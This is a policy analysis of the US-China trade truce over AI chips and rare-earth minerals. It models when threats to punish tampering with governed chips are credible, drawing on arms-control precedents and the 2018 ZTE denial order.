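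Both sides nevertheless carried out the September agreement. Washington moved the end of its affiliates-rule suspension from 9 November to 10 January, DIGITIMES reports. On 9 November China extended its pause on the October 2025 rare-earth rules to 10 January. It did the same for its pauses on additional tariffs, port fees, export controls on 16 American entities and measures against 11 companies on its Unreliable Entity List, according to Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*.

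A week later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department took the step that Eurasia Group had warned about. It announced the remote-access rule, formally dated 19 November, which limits the computing power that Chinese firms can rent abroad. The rule does not cut off access completely. It has a threshold and a grace period, and Chinese firms can still rent capacity in data centres inside the United States, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan.

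Beijing responded the next day with two warnings. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce said it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. One easy countermeasure was to let the pause in China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on 27 November, which would restore the ban.

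Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi met him at the airport, a courtesy Chinese leaders had almost never extended in nearly five decades, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Trump brought Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped write the new rule, to the talks the next day. Xi called for keeping unresolved disagreements from escalating. The first official accounts of the meeting mentioned neither a withdrawal of the rule nor a starting date for the tariff cuts the two governments had been discussing since September.

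On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List. The next day China extended the minerals pause, which was due to end three days later. Shortly afterwards a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. The Straits Times found no evidence that Beijing had coordinated the two announcements.

The minerals pause now ends on 27 January 2027, a date that Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) takes directly from the ministry. Other reports are less clear. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) gives both "through 2027" and 27 January, while The Straits Times implies that the pause will end with the rest of the truce on 10 January. The 17-day gap probably exists only because Beijing added two months to each of its old deadlines, but it does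 let Beijing see what happens to the truce before deciding about the metals.

The pause also leaves part of the December 2024 measure in force. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China still forbids exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes.

As of 5 December, China had not announced the countermeasures it had threatened. Trump told Fox News that he expected to see Xi at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Life.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026). The summit gives both governments a reason to avoid a quarrel until then.

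### The "re-escalation switch"

Chinese analysts describe their government's restraint as patience. Zhao Minghao, of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, told The Straits Times that China was maintaining the truce and keeping the AI dispute from spilling over into it. He denied that Beijing was overlooking the new curbs. "Beijing retains a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further," he said.

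Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Commerce, gave a similar but more conditional account. He said China recognised that American agencies had "different practices" and was giving Washington time to decide what it wanted. He said China's response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies. Waiting is sensible because the rule's grace period runs until February and nobody yet knows how strictly the Commerce Department will enforce it.

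Zhu Feng of Nanjing University was less hopeful. He called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but told China Money Network that summits would not change America's decision to compete with China. By his account, Beijing does not expect its restraint to win it better treatment on chips.

These explanations are hard to check, because a government that was afraid to retaliate would also want its experts to call its inaction patience. Zhou works for the ministry that would have to carry out the threat, so his remarks may be part of the threat.

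China can legally restore the minerals ban on 27 January without a new law or even an announcement. But the ban won no concessions from Washington in its first weeks, and the estimated cost to the United States of losing Chinese gallium is modest. Beijing's stronger options are the October 2025 rules, which return on 10 January unless it extends the pause, and the April licences, which it never gave up. It can use those licences to apply pressure without admitting it, and it may already be doing so, since American officials have complained throughout the truce that rare earths arrive too slowly.

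### Elections, lobbying and the party congress

Some American concessions may have come from Trump's own preferences rather than Chinese pressure. He approved the H200 sales without a new mineral threat, and at Shenzhen he seemed happy to sell less advanced products while withholding the most advanced chips. If he wanted to sell the chips anyway, the sales are poor evidence that China forced him to. His preferences don't so easily explain why his administration suspended the affiliates rule within six weeks of issuing it, after China had threatened every industry that uses rare earths.

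The administration was also divided over chip restrictions on the eve of the Shenzhen meeting, according to IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Beijing sees those divisions as a cause of the latest curbs and regards Trump as its best option. If so, Beijing could have held back to avoid embarrassing the one American who could soften the rule, even if it did not fear escalation.

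Nvidia's lobbying is another possible explanation. Jensen Huang met Trump days before the administration allowed H20 sales again in July 2025. In November 2026 Huang stepped down as chief executive, after reports of a relationship with a woman whom American intelligence officials suspected of working for China. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) notes that NPR had not verified the claims. The remote-access rule came out within days. Although the timing suggests that Nvidia's influence had been holding such measures back, the rule was probably on its way already, because a US agency had been studying the rentals since August. The rule also stayed in place when Trump helped bring Huang back later that month.

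The rule's timing also fits the American elections, as it appeared 13 days after the Republicans lost the midterms on 3 November. A magnet shortage that closed car plants would have hurt the party far more in October. Political conditions may be less favorable to Beijing in the new year. William Yang, of the International Crisis Group, expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter controls on high-end chips.

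Xi is likely to win a fourth term at the Communist Party's leadership congress in 2027, and The Straits Times argues that he wants stable relations with the United States until then. He is also busy with purges at the top of the party. On the day China extended the minerals pause, it announced an investigation into a fourth member of the Politburo.

Elections and party congresses change how much harm a government will accept, so they are consistent with deterrence as an explanation. They also make the results harder to apply to other years. If China held back in November 2026 because of its party congress, it may not hold back in 2028.

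### Which view survives best

| Exchange | Chinese dominance | American dominance | Mutual deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Poor fit: Washington kept its chip curbs | Poor fit: Beijing kept its ban | Partial fit: both used limited measures |
| April to July 2025 | Good fit: Washington gave up the H20 block | Partial fit: magnets flowed after new American curbs | Partial fit: both caused real harm, then traded |
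| September to November 2025 | Partial fit: Washington suspended a rule in force | Partial fit: Beijing suspended an older ban too | Good fit: both withdrew their newest measures |
| June to August 2026 | Poor fit: Washington kept adding restrictions | Poor fit: Beijing hit back | Good fit: both chose narrow targets |
| November 2026 | Poor fit: Washington curbed rented computing | Good fit so far: Beijing only protested | Partial fit: the curb was large but incomplete |

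The view that China has escalation dominance fit events best in 2025, when the magnet shortage was new and American factories had small stocks. It has fit much less well since, because Washington has imposed chip curbs after every round of mineral controls, including a curb that threatens a large part of China's planned computing. If the United States had no useful reply to China's mineral controls, we would expect it to have stopped restricting chips by November 2026.

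American dominance, by contrast, explains little of 2025 but fits November 2026 better than either alternative, because Washington escalated and Beijing kept exporting the minerals. It is too early to conclude much from this. Only 19 days passed between the announcement of the rule and 5 December, although Beijing's strongest reply to a chip rule in 2025 took ten days. Beijing might be waiting for the Miami summit or the first licence refusals, and the pattern would look quite different if it let the pause lapse in January.

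The exchanges of 2025 and 2026 fit mutual deterrence better than the other explanations. Neither government made its most damaging move in those two years. China never stopped all magnet exports to the United States, and Washington never stopped all chip sales to China or withdrew the engineers who service China's chipmaking machines. Neither government got the concession it most wanted, either. Washington refused to sell China its best chips in every round of bargaining, and China kept the April 2025 licensing system that Washington wanted removed.

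However, part of this success is weak evidence for mutual deterrence, which predicts less than the other views and fits almost any exchange of moderate measures. It is also mainly a claim about moves that governments didn't make, and they may have had other reasons for holding back. Washington may have spared chip sales because it wanted the revenue, and Beijing may have spared magnet exports to protect its magnet makers. The remote-access rule is the hardest case for this view to explain, because Washington targeted the part of the chip supply that it can cut off fastest.

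The record is also small, and its five exchanges provide less evidence than five independent cases would, because officials on both sides learned from each one and Trump and Xi faced each other in all but the first. The deals covered tariffs, soybeans, port fees and aircraft as well, so it is impossible to say what either side got in return for any one concession.

The worst periods were also short. The magnet shortage of spring 2025 lasted about two months, and the October crisis three weeks. Short disputes favour China, and they are almost no guide to how a long confrontation would go. China won only partial concessions even under these favourable conditions, which is a further reason to doubt that it has escalation dominance.

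The balance may not last. *The US-China trade war seems to have subsided* (2026) argues that neither government has offered the assurances that could prevent new hostilities, and that both are using the truce to prepare for the next round. Congress may pass its chip measures in December, and China must decide whether to restore two paused measures, the October rare-earth rules by 10 January and the minerals ban by 27 January. If China restores either and Washington then withdraws the remote-access rule, Chinese escalation dominance will look much stronger. If China lets tougher chip laws pass and extends both pauses again, its restraint will be harder to explain as patience.

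## When a threat to punish chip tampering is believable

In January 1961, while governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published an essay in Foreign Affairs called "After Detection—What?" Most of the debate was about how to detect a secret test. Iklé pointed out that a government tempted to cheat would also consider what the other side would do after catching it. Even excellent inspectors would not deter a violator who expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) calls Iklé's question the fundamental one in arms control compliance.

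If Chinese firms tampered with governed chips, even openly, Beijing could discourage a penalty by threatening to withhold magnets. The firms could get around a chip ban by smuggling, and China could make up part of the loss by using more of Huawei's chips.

Iklé had examined possible reactions to a violation in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would restrain cautious violators better than adventurous ones, and would be hard to keep up because the injured government might care more about some long-term policy than about one evasion. A government whose inspectors found altered chips during trade talks with Beijing might likewise care more about the talks than about the tampering.

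Iklé also distinguished measures that restore the earlier situation from measures that punish. If the other side only restores the situation, a violator who escapes detection comes out ahead, and one who is caught is no worse off than before. He summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Switching off altered chips only restores the earlier situation, so it would be a weak deterrent on its own.

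Disabling a laboratory's chips might not restore the earlier situation, because it would not remove a model the laboratory had already trained on them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of AI models that anyone can download, observes that chip controls likewise cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

Expecting to be caught does not always deter a violation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, 700 km from the nearest border and not facing outward. According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), Soviet leaders expected the United States to discover the radar quickly but built it anyway because they thought Washington would treat it as a technical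 matter.

### Two conditions

Suppose the target state is deciding whether to let its firms tamper with governed chips. It gains *G* from the tampering. The enforcing state detects the tampering with probability *p* and, having detected it, imposes a penalty with probability *q*. The penalty costs the target *L*. Tampering is a bad bet for the target if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *G*

The enforcing state has its own decision to make once it has detected the tampering. Upholding the rule is worth *R* to it. Imposing the penalty costs it *C* in lost sales and other direct harm, and with probability *r* the target retaliates, which costs a further *K*. The enforcing state does better by punishing if

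*R* > *C* + *r* × *K*

| | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *G* | Target's gain from tampering | 10 |
| *L* | Target's loss from the penalty | 40 |
| *p* | Chance of detection | 0.8 |
| *q* | Chance of punishment after detection | Must exceed 0.31 |
| *R* | Value to the enforcing state of upholding the rule | 12 |
| *C* | Enforcing state's own cost of punishing | 3 |
| *K* | Enforcing state's loss from retaliation | 20 |
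| *r* | Chance of retaliation | Must be below 0.45 |

With these values, the target expects to lose 0.8 × *q* × 40, or 32*q*, so it holds back only if *q* is above about 0.31. The enforcing state punishes only if 12 is more than 3 + 20*r*, so *r* must be below 0.45.

Now suppose the target convinces the enforcing state that the chance of retaliation is 0.6. The expected loss from punishing would then be 15, more than the 12 that punishing would protect, so the enforcing state does not punish. If the target foresees this, it sets *q* to zero and tampers. Better location checks wouldn't help, because even if *p* rose to 1, the target would be deterred only if it believed that the chance of punishment was above 0.25.

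A stockpile of magnets would help more. If it halved the enforcing state's loss from retaliation, the state would punish as long as *r* was below 0.9. Spending on magnets could therefore protect chip controls better than spending on improving the controls.

The enforcing state can sometimes bluff because the target has to guess *R*. Suppose the target thinks *R* is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 20, and both sides put the chance of retaliation, *r*, at 0.5. The enforcing state would punish only if *R* were above 13, and the target puts the chance of that at 7 in 16, or about 0.44, which is enough to deter it. If *R* is actually 12, the enforcing state would not punish, so its threat is a bluff. With the other numbers unchanged, the bluff works whenever *r* is between 0.45 and 0.6, but only until the target tests it.

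Governments do run such tests. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) lists small evasions as one way to learn how well an adversary is watching and whether it is willing to respond. Lippitz and Strait wrote the paper at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their condition for Soviet compliance with a strategic weapons treaty is much like the target's condition above. They combine detection and response in a single probability because evidence that leads to no response is of little concern to the country under inspection.

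Washington's behaviour since 2025 would give Beijing conflicting evidence about *q*. The Trump administration suspended the affiliates rule within six weeks of issuing it, but in November 2026 it restricted rented computing shortly before China's pause on its minerals ban was due to expire.

### Why tampering is harder to punish than open defiance

Chip tampering has to be proved, unlike a government's open breach of a rule, and the target of the threat can dispute the evidence. A governed chip might fail a location check because someone altered it, or because of a network fault or a badly installed update.

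Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose a country has 100,000 governed chips, of which 1,000 are altered, and the check flags 90 percent of the altered chips and 2 percent of the others. It flags 900 altered chips and 1,980 unaltered ones. Fewer than a third of the flagged chips are altered, so an official who cut off a customer on that evidence alone would usually be wrong.

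Punishing more readily can even weaken deterrence, because a buyer who expects a penalty anyway has less reason to obey. Lippitz and Strait's condition takes account of this. They give the target's best outcome, undetected cheating, a value of 1 and its worst, punishment while innocent, a value of 0. Accepted compliance is worth *a* and punished cheating *b*. If *x* is the chance that a cheater is punished and *y* the chance that an honest buyer is left alone, the target complies when

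*x*(1 − *b*) + *ya* > 1

If *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.2, an inspector who punishes 60 percent of cheaters and spares 95 percent of honest buyers gets a total of about 1.15, which is enough. A harsher inspector who punishes 80 percent of cheaters but spares only 40 percent of honest buyers gets 0.92, which is too low.

Allies may also doubt the evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia (the "Yellow Rain" allegations). It failed to persuade many allies, and Roberts reports that many concluded they could not trust America to get the evidence right. He adds that others sometimes find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in a punishment. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan would all lose business in a wider chip cut-off, so they would have reason to question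 the evidence.

Iraq shows the doubts can be justified. In 2003 the United States and Britain went to war partly because they believed Iraq had kept large stocks of chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of them soon after the 1991 war, but then obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed this. Governments that remember the episode may want strong proof before they punish anyone over a failed chip check.

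The culprit in a tampering case will often be a private firm, or appear to be one. A reseller could alter the chips and then close down, and its government could promise an investigation. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a similar difficulty, the "missing chips problem", in which a government lets chips disappear but can plausibly deny involvement. If the enforcing state punishes only the firm, the firm's government risks little by tolerating the next offender. If it punishes the whole country, it may hurt a government that didn't know about the tampering, and it gives that government a grievance to justify retaliation.

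Chip tampering can also call for a penalty that looks out of proportion, because the penalty has to be larger when detection is unlikely. If punishment is certain after detection, offsetting a gain of 10 takes a penalty of 12.5 at a detection rate of 0.8 and a penalty of 50 at a rate of 0.2. But an enforcing state that cut off a country's AI industry over a few hundred altered chips would have trouble keeping its allies, and the target would be more likely to retaliate. The larger penalty could therefore deter less, because fewer people would expect the enforcing state to impose it.

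### Small violations and the stability-instability paradox

Mutual deterrence can make small violations safer to commit. If two nuclear powers are both sure that neither wants an all-out war, each may feel freer to start a limited fight because the other is unlikely to escalate far. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. Arms Control Wonk's *Fred Iklé on the Second Nuclear Age* counts two limited wars between nuclear-armed states, and India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025.

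By the same logic, a Chinese firm that alters only a few chips has little reason to fear a wide cut-off. It would also be harder to catch. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) but might miss smaller ones.

In the invented example, suppose the target divides its tampering into six incidents and upholding the rule is worth 2 each time instead of 12 at once. Even if the enforcing state were certain that the target wouldn't retaliate, it would lose 3 to gain 2 by punishing an incident, so it would ignore each one if it judged them separately.

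The enforcing state could instead add up the harm from successive incidents. If the chance of retaliation is 0.4, punishing has an expected loss of 11, so the state would tolerate five incidents, with a total harm of 10, and punish the sixth. A target that knew this would stop after five, so the threat would deter one-sixth of the tampering.

The paradox also applies to small penalties, since Beijing wants to avoid the worst outcome too. Mutual deterrence therefore makes small violations easier to get away with, but also easier to punish if the enforcing state has a roughly proportionate penalty available.

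### Reasons to expect punishment anyway

Some violations would be too dangerous to ignore. If a military laboratory altered chips to train a model for attacking power grids, upholding the rule could be worth far more than 12 to the enforcing state. In the example, once that value, *R*, exceeds 23, the state punishes even if retaliation is certain. Iklé argued that the violation itself could make a state more willing to punish, because it would remove doubts about the violator's intentions. For instance, a government that had thought of China mainly as a customer might reconsider that view.

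Koch and colleagues' history supports the view that the stakes matter most. They studied four cases of cheating on arms control: Germany after 1919, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea from 1992. In three of them the violator generally cared far more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it, and the enforcers tired of the effort or disagreed with one another. Iraq offered economic benefits to Russia, France and China, which then argued for easing the sanctions.

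The Krasnoyarsk radar was the exception. The United States found it in 1983 and insisted that the Soviet Union dismantle it. Soviet negotiators offered a series of compromises, several linked to American radars in Greenland and England. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy it. Koch and colleagues attribute his decision to American persistence and his wish for better relations with the West.

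This is only partly encouraging for chip controls. Washington imposed no penalty tailored to the radar, so the case supports patience more than punishment. It also took six years, while AI chips are useful for training leading models for about four years. As Koch and colleagues acknowledge, all four cases involve violations, so they can't show how often fear of punishment has kept governments from cheating.

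Repeated dealings give the enforcing state a further reason to act. Suppose the chance of retaliation is 0.7, so that punishing carries an expected loss of 17. The state would not accept that loss over a single violation worth 12. But if ignoring the violation would add a 50 percent chance of another just as serious, punishing also avoids an expected loss of 6, and *R* rises to 18. The state would then punish at any chance of retaliation below 0.75. American officials would also consider other buyers, since every country with governed chips would watch how Washington treated the first serious case.

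The target can build a reputation too. Beijing might expect that giving in to the first penalty would invite more, so it could retaliate at a loss to discourage the next one. Repetition raises the stakes for both sides and doesn't clearly favour the enforcing state.

Retaliation also hurts the target, so the target has reason to retaliate only if doing so might get the penalty lifted. Suppose the target would lose 15 by retaliating and 40 from the penalty. Retaliation is then worthwhile if the target thinks the chance that the enforcing state will give in exceeds 15/40, or 0.375. An enforcing state with a record of holding out can lower that estimate, which makes retaliation less likely and punishment easier.

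A government known for giving in is more likely to face retaliation when it punishes, so it has more reason not to punish. Fishman thinks the past year has given Chinese leaders grounds to doubt that the United States would accept the harm from escalating. In spring 2025 Ford temporarily closed its Explorer factory after running short of magnets, and the administration hurried into negotiations.

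Better preparation could make a threat to punish chip tampering more believable. Fishman points out that polls in 2022 showed most Americans were willing to pay more for fuel to punish Russia for invading Ukraine, but President Biden still held back from aggressive sanctions on Russian oil. Koch and colleagues recommend deciding before an agreement takes effect which violations are likely and how to answer them, and never drawing a red line that the government isn't prepared to enforce. In 1982 the Reagan administration set up a permanent "Red Team" to work out how the Soviet Union might cheat. A similar team for governed chips could also work out how China would respond to a penalty.

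### Keeping chips as a threat or withholding them now

An enforcing state can threaten to take away only what the target still has or expects to receive, so Washington cannot threaten to withhold chips that it already withholds to weaken China. If it waits to restrict them, however, the restrictions may come too late to weaken China. Fishman points out that if China invaded Taiwan, economic attrition would do little unless the war was long.

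The Trump administration has been divided over whether to sell chips to China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio is among those who want tighter restrictions to slow China's progress in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has spoken of getting China "addicted" to American chips.

Withholding chips can make the threat to punish tampering ineffective. Suppose, in the example, that the United States has already denied China most of the chips it wanted, so that China would lose 10 instead of 40 if the rest were cut off, while tampering with the remaining governed chips is still worth 10. With a detection rate of 0.8, China expects to lose at most 8 by tampering, so no threat to cut off the rest would deter it, even if it were sure that Washington would follow through.

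Selling more chips gives the target more to lose from a cut-off, but also more to tamper with. If the chance of detection is 0.8 and the chance of punishment is 0.5, added sales weaken deterrence unless each extra unit of gain from tampering comes with more than 2.5 extra units of loss from a cut-off. Added sales also give China more computing power even if no one tampers, which is the main objection from Rubio's side and a serious one. A government that thinks the next two years of AI development will be decisive may be right to keep the chips at home and give up the leverage.

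Governed chips could make this choice easier, because the seller could threaten not to renew the licences on chips it has already delivered. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes such a control and also suggests exporting chips with limited networking to countries that could not buy normal ones. These chips would be much less useful for training a large model, but a country could still come to rely on them for everyday AI services. The exporter would give up less of its lead and could still threaten to take those services away.

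Buyers also have to believe that obeying the rules will keep their chips running. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that Washington will cut China off for some other reason, such as a dispute over tariffs. The threatened penalty then takes away only 70 percent as much on average, or 28 instead of 40, so the chance of punishment has to exceed 0.45 instead of 0.31 to deter tampering. Every unrelated use of chip sanctions makes the threat against tampering a little weaker.

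Fishman, who is mainly concerned with American economic influence in general, proposes that Congress name sectors the president cannot sanction without its approval. A similar law could protect buyers of governed chips who pass their checks, making it harder for a president to use those chips in a tariff dispute. Beijing might still not trust the law, since Congress could repeal it, and the AI Overwatch Act shows that many members of Congress would rather deny China the better chips altogether.

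### What published proposals say about penalties

Much of the research on governed chips concerns detection. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider methods for checking where a chip is, who is using it and what for. These methods could be ready in about a year and would raise *p*. Avellar and Grunewald favour those that private companies can carry out alongside BIS, because the agency has few staff.

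Several proposals build the penalty into the chip. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that a chip could deactivate itself or alert the authorities when it detects tampering. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also places enforcement in the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of verification methods, includes chips that destroy their own capabilities when someone breaks into them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes designs in which an intrusion blows microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip, and others in which the issuer withholds a licence signal from chips in the wrong country. Four of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches, and three include licences that a chip can check offline.

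Automatic penalties make punishment nearly certain once a chip detects tampering. The chip shuts itself down, so no president has to decide whether the evidence is good enough or whether car factories have enough magnets to withstand retaliation. But the penalty may be no larger than the loss of that chip, and a firm that fools the sensor avoids it. The target country could also retaliate afterwards and demand replacements, which would return the decision to politicians.

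Less has been written about what a government should do beyond the chip. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside the institutions that would penalise violations, along with legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists how to respond to a serious violation as an open challenge. Its options include breaking the agreement in return, sanctions, export controls, and cyber or physical attacks.

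Aarne and Petrie propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to prove how the owner uses the chip or to enforce rules directly. In most of their discussion of security, they assume that detectable attacks "can then be deterred through various forms of retaliation". Later they use a simple model to examine whether two rival powers would keep an agreement on AI.

In the model, continued cooperation is worth 1 to each side. If one side cheats and the other discovers it, both abandon the agreement and race. Winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the race has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and the cheater otherwise wins with probability *w*, the race is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × *w* to the cheater on average, which is less than cooperation when *w* is below about 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection would keep *w* closer to 0.5, so the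 agreement should hold.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the injured side will always quit the agreement. Racing is worth at most 0.68 to that side in the model, compared with 1 for cooperation, so if it discovered a few hundred altered chips, it would do much better to complain and stay in. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model treats violations as all-or-nothing, and that how states handle less clear-cut cases may matter a good deal in practice. The model also omits further retaliation by the cheater, such as an embargo on magnets.

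The most detailed treatment of penalties is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. A state under suspicion has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware.

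The draft also addresses some of the problems that make tampering hard to punish. It holds each state responsible for stopping prohibited research within its territory, even when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Members also promise not to answer a measured protective action with reprisals or sanctions, which in the example means promising to make *r* zero.

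A state willing to break the rules on AI might break that promise too, particularly if it disputed the evidence. Under the draft, the Council can order a surprise inspection only by consensus, so any member could block one. According to the draft's commentary, sanctions did not stop North Korea from continuing its nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The commentary suggests making it harder to leave by having American and Chinese officials install kill switches that would let either country permanently shut down the other's AI chips. Each would then have a quick penalty that didn't depend on trade. But the other could retaliate in kind within minutes, so neither would probably use the switch over a small violation.

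## Which penalties would survive a threat of retaliation

A small penalty can deter more than a large one if the enforcing state would impose only the small one. In the invented example, the target would lose 40 from a cut-off, but the enforcing state would not risk imposing one once the chance of retaliation reached 0.45. Suppose the enforcing state also has a milder penalty. The target would lose 15 from it, and the enforcing state would lose 1 by imposing it. Because the penalty is mild, retaliation is less likely (0.3) and does less harm (5).

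The enforcing state now expects to lose 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 by punishing. It punishes because upholding the rule is worth 12. It would do so even if retaliation were certain, because it would still lose only 6. The outcome therefore depends on whether the enforcing state detects tampering, since the target must expect a penalty whenever it does.

| Chance of detection | Target's expected loss | Gain from tampering | Result |
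|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 10 | The target complies |
| 0.6 | 9 | 10 | The target tampers |

The threshold is a detection rate of two-thirds. A penalty of 40 that was certain to be imposed would need a detection rate of only 25 percent, so small penalties need much better detection. Reaching two-thirds is not always hard, though. If one check catches 60 percent of tampering, a second, independent check needs to catch only a little over a sixth of what the first one misses.

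A small penalty also works better against a target that divides its tampering into six incidents, each worth 2 to the enforcing state. The state tolerated five incidents with the large penalty, but with the small one it would ignore only the first, since 2 is less than 2.5, and punish the second, when the total reached 4.

All this assumes that a mild penalty draws mild retaliation. If Beijing might respond with a magnet embargo, a loss of 20 for the enforcing state, that state would impose the mild penalty only if it put the chance of an embargo below 0.55. This is only slightly higher than the 0.45 threshold for the large penalty.

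### Seven penalties compared

The last column is an estimate based on how Beijing has answered American measures since 2024.

| Penalty | How fast it hurts | Whom it hurts | How reversible it is | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More inspections | At once, but only slightly | The suspected firm | Fully | Refusal to admit inspectors |
| Loss of support and updates | Over months | The firm and its customers | Mostly | Protest |
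| Refusal of the next shipment | At the next delivery | The firm and the seller | Mostly | Protest, or pressure on the seller |
| Lapse of usage licences | Within the licence term, perhaps 30 days | The firm and everyone who uses its services | Technically easy, but trust may not return | Accusations of sabotage and refusal of governed chips |
| Blacklisting the firm | Within weeks for a manufacturer, more slowly for a chip user | The firm, its staff and its suppliers | Possible, but customers may have left | Listing of American firms |
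| Cutting off a sector | At once for rented computing, over a year or more for chips | Many innocent firms, and allied sellers | Difficult once buyers have changed suppliers | Slower mineral licences |
| Cutting off the country | The same, but more widely | The whole economy, and sellers everywhere | The most difficult | Broad mineral controls |

Inspections hardly punish anyone, but they make the other penalties more effective by raising the chance of detection. Beijing has barred Chinese firms from cooperating with American certification bodies, so inspectors in China would probably have to come from a third country.

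An AI chip keeps running without updates, but its owner misses bug fixes and, eventually, support for new kinds of model. A supplier that withheld security fixes would also leave any flaws in the chip's own controls unpatched, making the chip easier to tamper with.

Refusing the next shipment would cost the United States little. Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*, report that Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper data-centre products, which include the H200, to China in its latest quarter. That was about 2 percent of its revenue, and its forecast already assumes no data-centre computing sales to China. Yet the United States has many chips it could withhold. Appel (2026), in *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee said in November that Nvidia had sold at least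 879,000 powerful AI chips, with Commerce Department approval, to companies linked to the Chinese military.

A seller can also refuse a customer without waiting for the US government to act. Beijing then has no new American measure to retaliate against, although it can still pressure the seller, as it did when it summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20.

### ZTE, 2018

ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, is the closest precedent for punishing a firm that broke conditions it had accepted. In March 2017 it agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea, making false statements and obstructing justice, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018). It also accepted an independent monitor and a suspended denial order, according to the law firm Orrick's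 *ZTE Trade Controls Denial Order* (2018). If ZTE committed a further violation, BIS could activate the order and cut the company off from American exports for seven years.

ZTE triggered the denial order by making false statements about staff discipline. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, it told the US government that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees involved in the illegal sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for more information on 2 February 2018. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Order Activating Denial Order*, ZTE sent the promised letters of reprimand only about a month after that request, and all but one of the employees had received their 2016 bonuses. ZTE admitted on 6 March that its statements were false. BIS gave it a chance to respond and then activated the order on 15 April.

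American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, including Qualcomm's chips and Corning's glass, according to JD Supra. The law firm Steptoe notes that the order also restricted installation, maintenance, repair and testing, even for equipment outside American export rules if the person servicing it used something those rules covered. Within weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had ceased. Xi then asked Trump for a reprieve, and Trump granted it.

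To get the ban lifted, ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, on top of the $892 million it had paid under the 2017 settlement, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2018). The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) reports that ZTE also replaced its whole board and senior leadership, let in a compliance team with unusually wide access, and accepted a new ten-year suspended denial order. Washington lifted the ban in July, about three months after imposing it.

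The ZTE case shows how badly a cut-off can hurt a manufacturer. Some 70 percent of its components came from outside the United States, but a phone doesn't work without its processor, just as a car doesn't work without its magnets. An AI laboratory's installed chips would keep running, so only losing rented computing or the licences on those chips would hurt it nearly as much as the cut-off hurt ZTE.

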